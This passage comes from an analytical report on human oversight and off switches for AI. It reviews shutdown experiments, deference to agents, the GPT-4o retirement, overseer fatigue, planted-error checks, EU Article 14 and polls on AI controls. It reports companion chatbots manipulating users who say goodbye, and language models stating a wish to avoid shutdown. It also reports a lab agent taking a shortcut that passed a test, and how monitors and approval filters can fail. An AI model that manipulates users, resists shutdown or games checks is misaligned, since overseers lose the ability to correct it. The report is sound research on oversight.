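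Thirty-five of them (33%) did not switch it off at that point. This is close to Horstmann and colleagues' 30%, but it includes people who told the experimenter they didn't know what to do, so it isn't a rate of firm refusal. The experimenter assured these participants that switching Nao off was safe and would not harm it, and according to the published procedure everyone then did so. Reassurance from someone in charge seems to have been enough to overcome their reluctance. All participants heard the plea, so the experiment can't show how many would have hesitated without it.

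Őrsi and colleagues also tested whether being in charge of the robot makes people less likely to do as it asks. Some participants supervised Nao as it crossed a board, some took turns guiding each other as equals, and some only talked to it. Among supervisors, 28% left the robot on, compared with 34% of equals and 36% of those who only talked to it, differences that could easily be due to chance. Supervisors who switched it off tended to decide faster than those in the other groups, while supervisors who left it on took longer. Giving someone the role of supervisor may therefore affect how quickly they decide but have little effect on whether they switch the robot off.

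Beliefs about minds in general may matter too. Őrsi and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Spatola in which people who saw the mind as separate from the body were more likely to switch off a protesting robot. Someone who thinks hardware cannot produce a mind has less reason to believe that the robot is afraid.

### How the shutdown looks

Shutting down a machine can upset people even when the machine has no face or voice. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) asked 40 students to sort screws for about two minutes next to an industrial robotic arm that moved as if it were following their work. A researcher then asked them to switch the arm off to prevent overheating. For half of the students, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally do, and the arm collapsed. For the other half, the arm slowly folded in on itself before the motors stopped.

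After the abrupt shutdown, 17 of 20 people described the arm's movement in negative terms, mostly related to death, such as "lifeless" or "dying". Only three of 20 did so after the gradual one, and most of the others said the arm had gone to sleep or returned to its place. Oberlender and Erel did not measure whether anyone hesitated, and participants saw the movement only after pressing the switch. An upsetting shutdown might make people more reluctant the next time, but each participant switched the arm off only once.

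The gradual shutdown also made the arm seem more intelligent (3.6 versus 3.1 on a five-point scale) and more alive (3.1 versus 2.7). Adding a gentle shutdown to make the switch easier to use could therefore have mixed results. People may feel less as if they are killing the machine, but the iCat experiment suggests they hesitate longer to switch off a machine that seems intelligent.

### From robots to chatbots and agents

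There seem to be no published experiments in which people decide whether to shut down a chatbot or a software agent. The closest work concerns leaving a conversation. Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) describes a study of six manipulative ways companion chatbots can respond to a goodbye. These included expressing a need for the user, ignoring the goodbye, and implying that the user couldn't leave without permission. All six kept people chatting longer than an ordinary reply did, though some participants said they felt angry, guilty or creeped out.

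In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), which appears to describe the same research, paid participants chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes before sending a goodbye. The study also measured their curiosity about what the chatbot would write next, which is another possible reason for staying besides pity. Leaving a chat is also a much smaller step than shutting a system down, because the user can return to the chatbot later.

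People may feel less pity for software than for robots. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Loughnan and colleagues (2025) had 975 people rate 26 AI systems and other entities, and participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. Software also has no body to collapse. But survey answers may not predict how people react to a plea not to be switched off, since many of Horstmann's participants might also have said beforehand that a robot can't be afraid of the dark.

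A chatbot can also easily plead to be left on, because a plea consists only of words, and it may do so without anyone scripting it. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites earlier tests in which language models' stated preference for avoiding shutdown increased with more training on human feedback. People who read such a statement may feel sorry for the model or wonder whether it is right, even though the statement doesn't show that the model has a motive to survive.

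These experiments differ from real oversight mainly in the reason for stopping. The robots had done nothing wrong, and leaving them on harmed nobody. People switched them off because a game was over, data needed saving or a motor might overheat. An overseer who sees an agent copying customer records has a much stronger reason to act, so pity would probably delay them less. The experiments are good evidence that seeming alive can cause hesitation, but a poor guide to how long an overseer would hesitate in an emergency. Even a short delay could matter, because a software agent can delete a lot in 15 seconds.

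### When the machine seems to know better

People who feel no pity for a machine may still leave it running because they trust its judgment over their own. On the Volvo test track, one driver was about to steer but held back, expecting the car to avoid the obstacle. The off-switch game, a model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, helps show how the same reasoning can stop people from using an off switch.

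In the game, a machine can carry out its plan, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, the game examines a rational machine's incentives to let the person interrupt it, and how uncertainty about its objective affects those incentives. The person's decision matters just as much for oversight. They stop the machine when they believe that the value of letting it continue is negative.

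Suppose an agent is about to reorganise a customer database. Success is worth $1,000, failure costs $4,000, and stopping the agent gains and loses nothing. The person overseeing it should stop it if the chance of failure is above 20%. They notice something odd that, by itself, suggests a 50% chance of failure. Letting the agent continue would then lose $1,500 on average, so they should switch it off.

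Now suppose the person also thinks the agent would have noticed if its plan were bad. They believe the agent goes ahead with every good plan but abandons nine bad plans in ten, so the fact that it is still running seems to be strong evidence that the plan is good. Their estimate of the chance of failure falls from 50% to 9%. Continuing now seems to be worth about $545, so they leave the agent on. The table shows how this depends on their opinion of the agent.

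| Bad plans the person thinks the agent would abandon | Chance of failure after noticing the odd sign | How likely failure must look from the sign alone before they stop it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% |
| Half | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% | 71% |
| 99% | 1% | 96% |
| All | 0% | They never stop it |

The person in the last row has a working switch, knows how to use it and wants to prevent harm. But they won't press it, whatever warning signs they see, because they treat the agent's decision to continue as proof that continuing is safe.

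Deferring to the agent is correct if it really abandons 90% of bad plans. But if it can't detect a bad plan, or was never designed to avoid this kind of damage, the fact that it is still running is no evidence that the plan is safe. The chance of failure is still 50%, and leaving the agent on still loses $1,500 on average. The person also has less reason to defer when they have information that the agent lacks. For example, if last night's backup failed and the agent has no record of the failure, the fact that it continues is little evidence that the plan is safe without a backup.

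If a person defers too much to a machine, the machine also loses its reason to leave the decision to them. Suppose the machine is designed to do what is best for the person and estimates a 10% chance that its plan is bad. Acting alone is worth $500 on average ($900 in expected gains minus $400 in expected losses). Waiting for someone who can tell good plans from bad ones is worth $900, because that person will stop the bad ones. But if the person always lets the machine continue, waiting is worth only $500, the same as acting alone.

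None of the shutdown experiments tested this kind of deference. The robots made suggestions about coloured pegs or a route across a board, and participants had no reason to think a robot had better information about whether it should stay on.

### Losing a system people depend on

How much people lose by switching a system off depends on what they can do without it. Suppose a clinic's AI system books 200 appointments a day, and a fault starts ruining 50 of them, leaving 150 good bookings. If the staff can book only 120 by hand, the clinic gets more good bookings by leaving the faulty system on. If the staff can book 180, the clinic should switch it off. The best choice can therefore change even when the manager's opinion of the system stays the same.

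People may also fight to keep a system because they are attached to it, even if they don't believe it is the best at anything. Usefulness and attachment both motivated users to protest when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a language model it had launched in May 2024. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. The protests began within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers.

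*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with this hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 13% described GPT-4o as useful, for example as part of a creative business, and about 27% expressed attachment, for example by calling it a friend. These figures include the 6% that did both, so more than three-quarters of the posts that expressed attachment did not mention usefulness. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their feelings in public, so the percentages describe the protest and not GPT-4o's users in general.

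Perceived capability clearly matters to users who wanted to keep GPT-4o because it was useful. Some thought GPT-5 was less creative or less reliable for their work, even though OpenAI presented it as its most advanced model. A better replacement might satisfy someone who needs help with their business. Perceived capability explains much less of users' attachment to GPT-4o, because a better model can't replace a particular friend. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." Another had named their assistant Rui and felt that it was no longer Rui without GPT-4o.

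The way a company withdraws a system may also affect the reaction. Among the 31 posts in Lai's sample that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", about half also made demands about users' rights, compared with 15% of the rest. The group is small, and saying that a change was forced is already close to complaining about rights. Still, the difference suggests that some users objected to having no choice as well as to losing the model.

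OpenAI (2026) said it brought GPT-4o back because some paying users needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The company then changed the personality of later models and gave users more control over their tone. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February.

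OpenAI justified the timing partly by noting that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes. OpenAI also kept the model available to developers through its API, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, although Wu reports that it removed the most recent version from the API a few days later.

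OpenAI controlled the switch, but its customers' protests gave the company a reason not to use it. A company that pauses a model before release doesn't face this problem, because no customers depend on the model yet. People who say in a survey that they want AI systems to have an off switch might still object when a company uses it on their own assistant.

GPT-4o had also raised safety concerns. OpenAI withdrew an update to the model in April 2025 because it was too flattering, and later listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. If so, a model may be hardest to withdraw when the company's reason for withdrawing it is that users depend on it. Users' protests delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months but did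 not prevent it.

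## What keeps people checking

An overseer may stop checking because they think the system rarely fails, because a failure would have little effect on them, or because the work has worn out their attention. A warning can change their beliefs about the system, and a penalty can give them more to lose if it fails. Neither will help much when a developer knows the risk and cares about it but has just read 200 harmless commands, so some remedies change the task instead.

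### Warning people about errors

Disclosing a system's accuracy made people rely less on weak advisers in the game-show experiment, but someone has to measure the accuracy first, so a general warning is easier to give. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested both in three experiments about a fictional disease. Non-experts diagnosed patients by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in images of tissue. An AI system labelled the first 60 images, getting 50 right and mislabelling all ten that had one particular mixture of cells. The researchers then turned the AI off and had people classify 25 more images alone, to see whether they would repeat its mistake.

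| What people read | Errors on that mixture, AI on | Errors on that mixture, AI off |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1 (175 people)** | | |
| 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% of the AI's recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| **Experiment 2 (198 people)** | | |
| AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| No warning | 30% | 28% |
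| **Experiment 3 (243 people)** | | |
| AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| No warning | 35% | 24% |
| The same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Warned people made fewer errors in every comparison, but some of the differences are weak evidence. In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly, so the results give little support to Vicente and Matute's advice to emphasise errors over accuracy. The general warning cut errors by almost half in the second experiment but made hardly any difference in the third while the AI was on. When those two experiments are pooled, the error rates while the AI was on were about 24% with a warning and 32% without one. After the AI was turned off, they were about 14% and 26%. The warning probably helps somewhat, but warned people with an AI still did far worse than people who had no AI.

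Misjudging the AI's overall accuracy doesn't explain these errors. In the first experiment, people who had read nothing about accuracy later estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, yet they followed its wrong labels most often. They seem to have known roughly how often it was wrong, but not when. A warning that named the difficult mixture might have helped more, but Vicente and Matute did not test one.

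Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, found no benefit from a more forceful instruction. Their 131 participants first sorted 216 images without advice, either into real and AI-generated pictures or into two types of geometric shape. On a later day they sorted the images again with advice from a supposed AI. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then recovered. Everyone read that the AI was very good but could make errors. One group also read that human intuition helps to spot errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

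The group told to be cautious accepted 44% of the wrong advice, compared with 46% in the other group, but it also accepted slightly less of the right advice. Overall, the cautioned group got 79.2% of answers right and the other group got 79.4%. Peters and Scharlau report that the instruction tended to make performance worse, but the difference is tiny and one of their four versions of the experiment showed a benefit, so the safer conclusion is that the instruction made no difference.

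The two studies most likely disagree because Vicente and Matute's participants could see the right answer for themselves. People without AI misclassified only 4% of the difficult images, so anyone the warning persuaded to look again would usually have corrected the label. Peters and Scharlau's participants, working alone, sorted only about two-thirds of the images correctly. When the AI's advice contradicted a participant's earlier answer, the AI was right about two times in three. Being sceptical could make them override the AI more often, but it couldn't help them tell when the AI was wrong.

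The comparison groups also differed, because Peters and Scharlau had told everyone that the AI could make errors. They therefore tested what an instruction adds to a warning. Their AI's errors followed no pattern that people could learn, while Vicente and Matute's AI always failed on the same mixture. Vicente and Matute also looked for harm mainly on the images the AI got wrong. On the other images, people made few errors whatever they had read, so scepticism barely reduced their accuracy.

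### Making overseers accountable

An overseer who believes a warning may still skip the check if someone else bears the loss. Accountability shifts some of that loss to the overseer. In the earlier example, if an employee bears all of each loss instead of a fifth, checking becomes worthwhile at an error rate of 1.25% rather than 6.25%. But no employer can make an employee bear a loss of $1 million, and paying employees to stay vigilant instead gets more expensive as errors get rarer.

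The threat of blame doesn't help people find errors they have no means of finding. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a Data & Society report, Passi and Singh (2026) warn that users of AI agents can become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures that others shaped. A developer might be formally responsible for an agent's work but have only ten minutes to review what it did in three hours. Threatening to fire that developer may make them reject anything unfamiliar, or make their approval look more careful without improving the review.

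Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives, and therefore proposes principles borrowed from democratic government. These include giving reasons for decisions, limiting how long people hold the role, and having several people decide together. Such arrangements help others catch errors, so they don't depend entirely on frightening one overseer into being careful.

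### Whether overseeing wears people down

Warnings and penalties assume that overseers could check well if they wanted to. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the work gradually takes this ability away.

An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than its user can read them, so the user falls back on shortcuts, such as approving a plan because it is well written. The user also gets out of practice, as Bainbridge warned, and loses track of the project, and then misses more errors. One prediction is that if the developer trains later models on users' approvals, those models may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

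Vicente and Matute's third experiment gives the argument some support. After only 60 images with the AI, people who had not been warned made its characteristic mistake 24% of the time when they worked alone, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. Working with a faulty system can therefore distort the judgement people need to correct it.

Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite, though, is about using AI rather than overseeing it. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but they weren't supervising an agent. Lost attention and lost skill also need different remedies, since a break may restore attention but only practice restores skill. And people can get better at overseeing by doing it, if they find out what they missed. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, feedback on earlier tasks seemed to help people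 fix silent defects. Mitchell and colleagues' claim is most convincing for overseers who never get such feedback, as is common when errors are silent.

One objection Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for someone to judge, while an agent acts and needs its user to follow a plan as it unfolds. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that reading explanations takes the same attention that the work uses up, and that explanations can be wrong. They also doubt that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, because nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this would require. They may be right, but a model that makes fewer errors can still do less harm overall.

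Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining many remedies. Some protect the overseer, such as enforced breaks, task rotation and regular practice without AI. Others change the job, such as removing output targets and ensuring that whoever approves a result doesn't also benefit from it. Mitchell and colleagues give no trial figures for planting errors, having overseers commit to an answer first or reducing approvals, but other experiments give some idea of what each could achieve.

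### Planting errors

A company can add known mistakes to a system's output and count how many the overseer catches, which an approval rate doesn't measure. Mitchell and colleagues call these mistakes canaries, and suggest that an overseer who misses one could take a break, switch tasks or be retrained.

Planted errors may also improve checking by making errors more common. If a system makes 10 errors in 1,000 items and the company adds 50 faulty items, the share of items with errors rises from 1% to almost 6%. The low-prevalence effect suggests that people would then miss a smaller share of the errors. But Wolfe and colleagues compared 1% with 50% in their experiment, so a rise to 6% might help only a little. The feedback people get on missed errors may matter more than this increase.

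Measuring one person's vigilance takes many planted errors. Someone who catches 70% of errors will still catch five out of five about one time in six. Even with 20 planted errors, an overseer who catches 16 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 56% to 94%.

Overseers who learn to recognise planted errors can score well and still miss the real ones. Mitchell and colleagues raise this risk for all measures of overseers' behaviour, and warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could repurpose to judge performance. When the AI is an agent, the company must also make sure that a planted command can't run even if the overseer approves it.

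### Answering before the AI does

A commit-first design makes the overseer record their own answer before seeing the AI's, so that the AI's answer can't influence it. Vicente and Matute's results suggest why this could help. In their third experiment, the AI's label appeared together with each image, and people who had not been warned misclassified 35% of the difficult images, while people who saw no labels misclassified 4%. If people had classified each image before seeing its label, they would nearly always have had a correct answer to compare with the label.

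But people don't always keep their first answer. Peters and Scharlau's participants had sorted every image alone on an earlier day. When their earlier answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, they followed the AI about 35% of the time. Some might have changed their answers even without the advice, because the task was hard and they weren't reminded of their earlier choices. But the game-show participants saw the AI's guesses right after making their own, and the worst AI adviser still made them less accurate.

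Committing first also gives up much of the time the AI saves. If doing a task takes 10 minutes and reviewing the AI's version takes 2, an overseer who must always do both spends 12 minutes on each item. Doing both for a random one in ten items would bring the average down to 3 minutes and would also keep the overseer in practice. A developer can't write a whole program before reading the agent's version, but could first write down what the program should return in a few cases. Doing so might have exposed the defect in the gym program.

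Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so a company that measures satisfaction may remove the feature that was working.

### Asking less often

Mitchell and colleagues also propose that agents ask for approval only when an action needs human judgement, and that they group related actions into one review. Software can check whatever needs no judgement. Claude Code users already reject plans more often than single commands, though that doesn't prove they read plans more carefully.

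Relieving fatigue would probably not be enough, because about five in six of Anthropic's testers approved the planted dangerous command even early in a session.

The gain could be much larger if the remaining requests were also more likely to be harmful. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and a user who must approve all of them stops one. If a filter instead passes the user only 50 actions, including eight of the harmful ones, and the user stops 60% of those eight, as people did with unwanted actions in Yan's experiment, the user will prevent about five harmful actions. The two that the filter missed will run without anyone seeing them, so the result depends heavily on the filter. Grouping carries a similar risk, because a harmful line is easy to miss in a batch of 400.

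### Supervising agents in a biology laboratory

These remedies are harder to apply when an agent's work takes many steps. Passi and Singh studied this problem in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers were testing whether agents could do ordinary scientific tasks. Passi also co-wrote the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so the two works are not independent. The fieldwork shows how errors escaped notice, but it doesn't measure how often people caught them.

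*Auditing* means reviewing an agent's work after it finishes. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. Instead, the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the result passed the laboratory's test. The researchers discovered the mistake only when they traced how the agent had reached its answer.

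Tracing how an AI system reached an answer can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log contained 7,230 words, about half an hour of reading, and the answer was two city names.

*Monitoring* means watching for problems while the agent works. The laboratory's lead researcher used a graph of the movements of a walking fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate. If they don't, the agent has probably processed the wrong data. A glance at the graph can be more useful than a long log, but some errors don't show up in it. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the graph still looks plausible. The team usually examined the agents' work after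 each run, so this example is better evidence of what a useful cue looks like than of how people cope with live supervision.

*Steering* means setting limits and giving instructions before the agent starts. The laboratory's researchers disagreed about how detailed these should be. A short prompt left the agent to make its own assumptions, while a long one could contain so much of the method that the scientist had already done the difficult part. In one small test, the agent did slightly better with the long prompt but cost more to run.

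Passi and Singh conclude that overseers can intervene effectively only if they understand the system, can see clearly what it is doing, and can control it. In the systems they observed, builders mostly provided ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval requests. Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and giving overseers the time, training and authority to halt an agent.

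### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets similar conditions for high-risk systems. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply such a system in a way that enables its overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
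- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

These duties fall on the provider. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify each identification separately before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. If two people each miss 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, 9% of false matches will get past both.

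Article 14 does not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. According to the National Law Review, the listed areas include employment, education and credit assessment, and their earlier deadline was 2 August 2026. Systems on the market before the new dates will be covered only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

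*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from July 2026, argues that a law can give people the power to intervene but not the judgement to use it. In its example, a lawyer spends two years reviewing contracts that an AI drafted. The lawyer can still reject any of them, but may no longer notice when one lacks an important clause. A stop button has the same limitation, because someone must first recognise a reason to press it.

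The experiments on warnings support this objection. Under Article 14, overseers are expected to remain aware of automation bias, but Vicente and Matute's participants often followed wrong labels even after a warning about AI errors. Poor judgement can also lead to harmful overrides. Laux describes how, during drafting, the European Parliament proposed telling overseers not to interfere where this would increase risks or harm performance. The final text of Article 14 has no such limit.

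Laux also criticised the draft for demanding effective oversight with little guidance on how to achieve it, and expected technical standards to supply the detail. Those standards are late, which is one reason the EU gives for postponing the rules. Under the regulation that postpones them, organisations also no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, only to take measures to support that understanding.

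A law can require evidence that overseers have good judgement, though it can't give them that judgement. The World Economic Forum article proposes that overseers demonstrate that they can override a system, and that they regularly practise working without it, as pilots practise flying without autopilot. A regulator could, for example, require a hospital to show each year what share of planted errors its radiologists catch. Someone other than the hospital should probably choose the errors, because the choice would affect the result.

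## Public beliefs about AI capability and support for controls

What voters think AI can do affects whether governments pass laws like Article 14. Most voters will never be asked to approve an AI agent's commands, but they can vote for stricter rules, sign a petition or refuse to buy a product.

Believing that AI has become more capable may lead people to check its work less but also to want more control over it. Suppose a new model fails half as often as the old one, but each failure does ten times as much harm because companies give the model more important work. The expected harm per task is then five times as high. Someone who uses the model to tidy spreadsheets mainly notices that it makes fewer mistakes, and so checks less, while someone who imagines it running a power grid has more reason to want strict rules. The same person can approve the model's commands unread at work and vote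 for tighter regulation.

Users also spend time on every check they make of an AI system, while survey respondents give up nothing when they express support for regulation, even if it would later raise prices or delay a useful product.

People can also want controls because they think AI performs poorly. A patient might support strict rules for medical AI because they expect it to misread scans, while a radiologist might support the same rules because they expect it to read scans well enough to replace radiologists. Both would give the same answer in a poll about those rules, despite holding opposite beliefs about AI's competence.

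### Competence, danger and nearness

Americans still rate AI as worse than people at every task they were asked about in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey by Gallup and Bentley University. But the share who thought so fell between 2023 and 2026, by seven percentage points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now think AI is about as good as a person rather than better.

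The same survey roughly measures how dangerous Americans think AI is by asking whether it does more harm than good. The share who think it does was almost the same in 2026 (39%) as in 2023 (40%), even though people came to see AI as more competent over that period. The share had dropped to 31% in 2025, so the increase over the last year alone might suggest that people grow more afraid of AI as they come to think it more capable.

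Other surveys measure perceived danger more directly. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 48.6% of 2,519 American adults surveyed in October 2025 saw AI as very or extremely risky for society. In a September 2026 poll for Politico, described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% a moderate one. Public First conducted the poll while warnings from current and former Anthropic employees were in the news, which may have influenced some answers.

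A third belief is about how soon much more capable AI will arrive. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports a survey of 1,026 Swedes, drawn from a random sample, between June and October 2024. Only 28.4% expected artificial general intelligence ever to arrive, and most of those thought it was more than 20 years away. Expectations may have changed a lot since then.

Americans seemed more inclined to expect advanced AI in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI. Three-quarters thought companies would develop "expert-level" AI. But respondents had first read a description of such systems and the names of companies working on them, which probably made the prospect seem more realistic.

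Many polls use a question that mixes all three beliefs. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report that 63% of 5,119 American adults told the Pew Research Center in February 2026 that AI was advancing "too quickly", while 2% said "too slowly". An October AP-NORC poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), put the first figure at 64%. Someone might answer "too quickly" because they expect AI to take their job next year, because they think it could escape human control in 2050, or because companies are selling products that don't work yet. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* adds that the meaning of "AI" shifts, so one person may answer with a chatbot in mind and another with a weapon.

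### Which controls people support

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has some of the better evidence on regulation because it publishes its questions and uses a probability panel, whose members are recruited by random sampling rather than from volunteers. Respondents said whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers more specific controls, but it is an advocacy group's poll.

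| Control | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More regulation | 1,320 US adults, June–July 2026 (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 68% said government had done too little, 8% too much |
| A pause to reduce risks | 2,064 US adults, September 2026 (The Blaze, on the Politico poll) | 48% for a pause, 31% for continuing, 22% unsure |
| An immediate pause until developers prove safety | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 (Future of Life Institute) | Just under two-thirds in favour |
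| Mandatory standards or an outright ban | 1,007 likely US voters, June 2026 (AI Policy Institute) | 66% for standards, 21% for a ban |
| A guaranteed off switch | The same voters | 86% in favour |

Support is high for rules and off switches but lower for measures that would stop development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same pattern among 2,051 adults in September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because respondents thought the United States had to compete with China.

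The two results on a pause differ by more than 15 points, probably in large part because the questions were different. The Politico poll asked people to choose between pausing and continuing. The Future of Life Institute told people that critics warned of "extreme risks" from superhuman AI, then asked how much they supported a pause. The 86% support for an off switch is also hard to interpret, since it's difficult to see why anyone would oppose one unless the question mentioned a drawback.

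*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied randomly in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first, roughly 56% against 44%. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and in China it was too small to be statistically significant.

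A 56–44 split is a clear preference, but a much weaker one than the headline polls suggest. When people have to give up something else they want for safety, many choose to keep it.

People can support regulation without expecting it to work. In the Pew survey, 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively.

### Who wants controls

People can find AI useful, expect good things from it and still want the government to control it. In Annenberg's panel, only 29% of people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54% of those who hadn't used it at all. Yet 63% of the heavy users said government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of non-users, a difference that could be due to chance. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most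 Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found support for more regulation among AI's heaviest users.

Opinions differ more sharply depending on how much harm people expect from AI. In Annenberg's previous survey in February and March, 83% of people who expected AI to have a very negative effect said government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive one, according to The Brighter Side's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety over innovation.

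Neither survey gives a separate estimate for people who think AI is highly competent. The Future of Life Institute's poll comes closest because it included a 16-question quiz on what AI can already do. Just under half of the participants knew that AI can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to avoid being shut down. Among the top scorers, 77% thought the possibility of AI becoming uncontrollable was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 52% of the lowest scorers.

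That gap is weak evidence that learning about capabilities makes people want controls. Top scorers were also more likely to call AI's benefits good reasons to develop it (91% compared with 68% of low scorers, in the case of curing diseases), so low scorers may have had fewer firm opinions about anything in the survey. Education might also explain some of the gap, since more than half of the top scorers had been to college, compared with under a quarter of the lowest. Because the quiz covered AI deception and resistance to shutdown, a high score partly measures awareness of dangers.

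Self-rated expertise shows a different pattern from quiz scores. Of those who said they had advanced or expert knowledge of AI, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people who worked in AI and 39% of both daily users and low scorers on the quiz. People who work in AI may understand it better, but they also earn money from it, and people who already like a technology are more likely to take it up.

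Statistical controls remove only some of these problems. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) related trust and perceived risk to support for slowing AI down or banning advanced kinds, among 1,099 Americans in the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey. It adjusted for gender, politics, race, income, education and exposure to AI, but the controls it lists don't include general distrust of new technology. Someone with that distrust will tend to rate AI as risky and to want limits on it, even if their view of the risks has no effect on their support for limits.

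### Experiments that change what people believe

Researchers can avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen people different information. The most direct test of the effect of nearness is an experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. They told three of the groups that experts expected "transformative AI" to cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, respectively, and gave the control group no date.

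Forecasts with earlier dates generally did not increase people's worry about losing jobs or their support for limiting automation, retraining workers or a universal basic income. Hearing any forecast raised concern about unemployment somewhat but did not change the policies people wanted. *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (UC Merced, 2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised personal worry, perhaps because people found it more believable.

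This result is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that support for controls depends on how soon people expect job losses. The forecasts hardly changed people's own estimates of when job losses would come, so the experiment couldn't show much about the effect of changing those estimates. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and the experiment would miss a real effect of five percentage points on a yes-or-no question more than half the time. It also took place in March 2024, when a forecast for 2026 would have been easier to dismiss. The questions were about policies for protecting jobs rather than pauses or shutdown powers.

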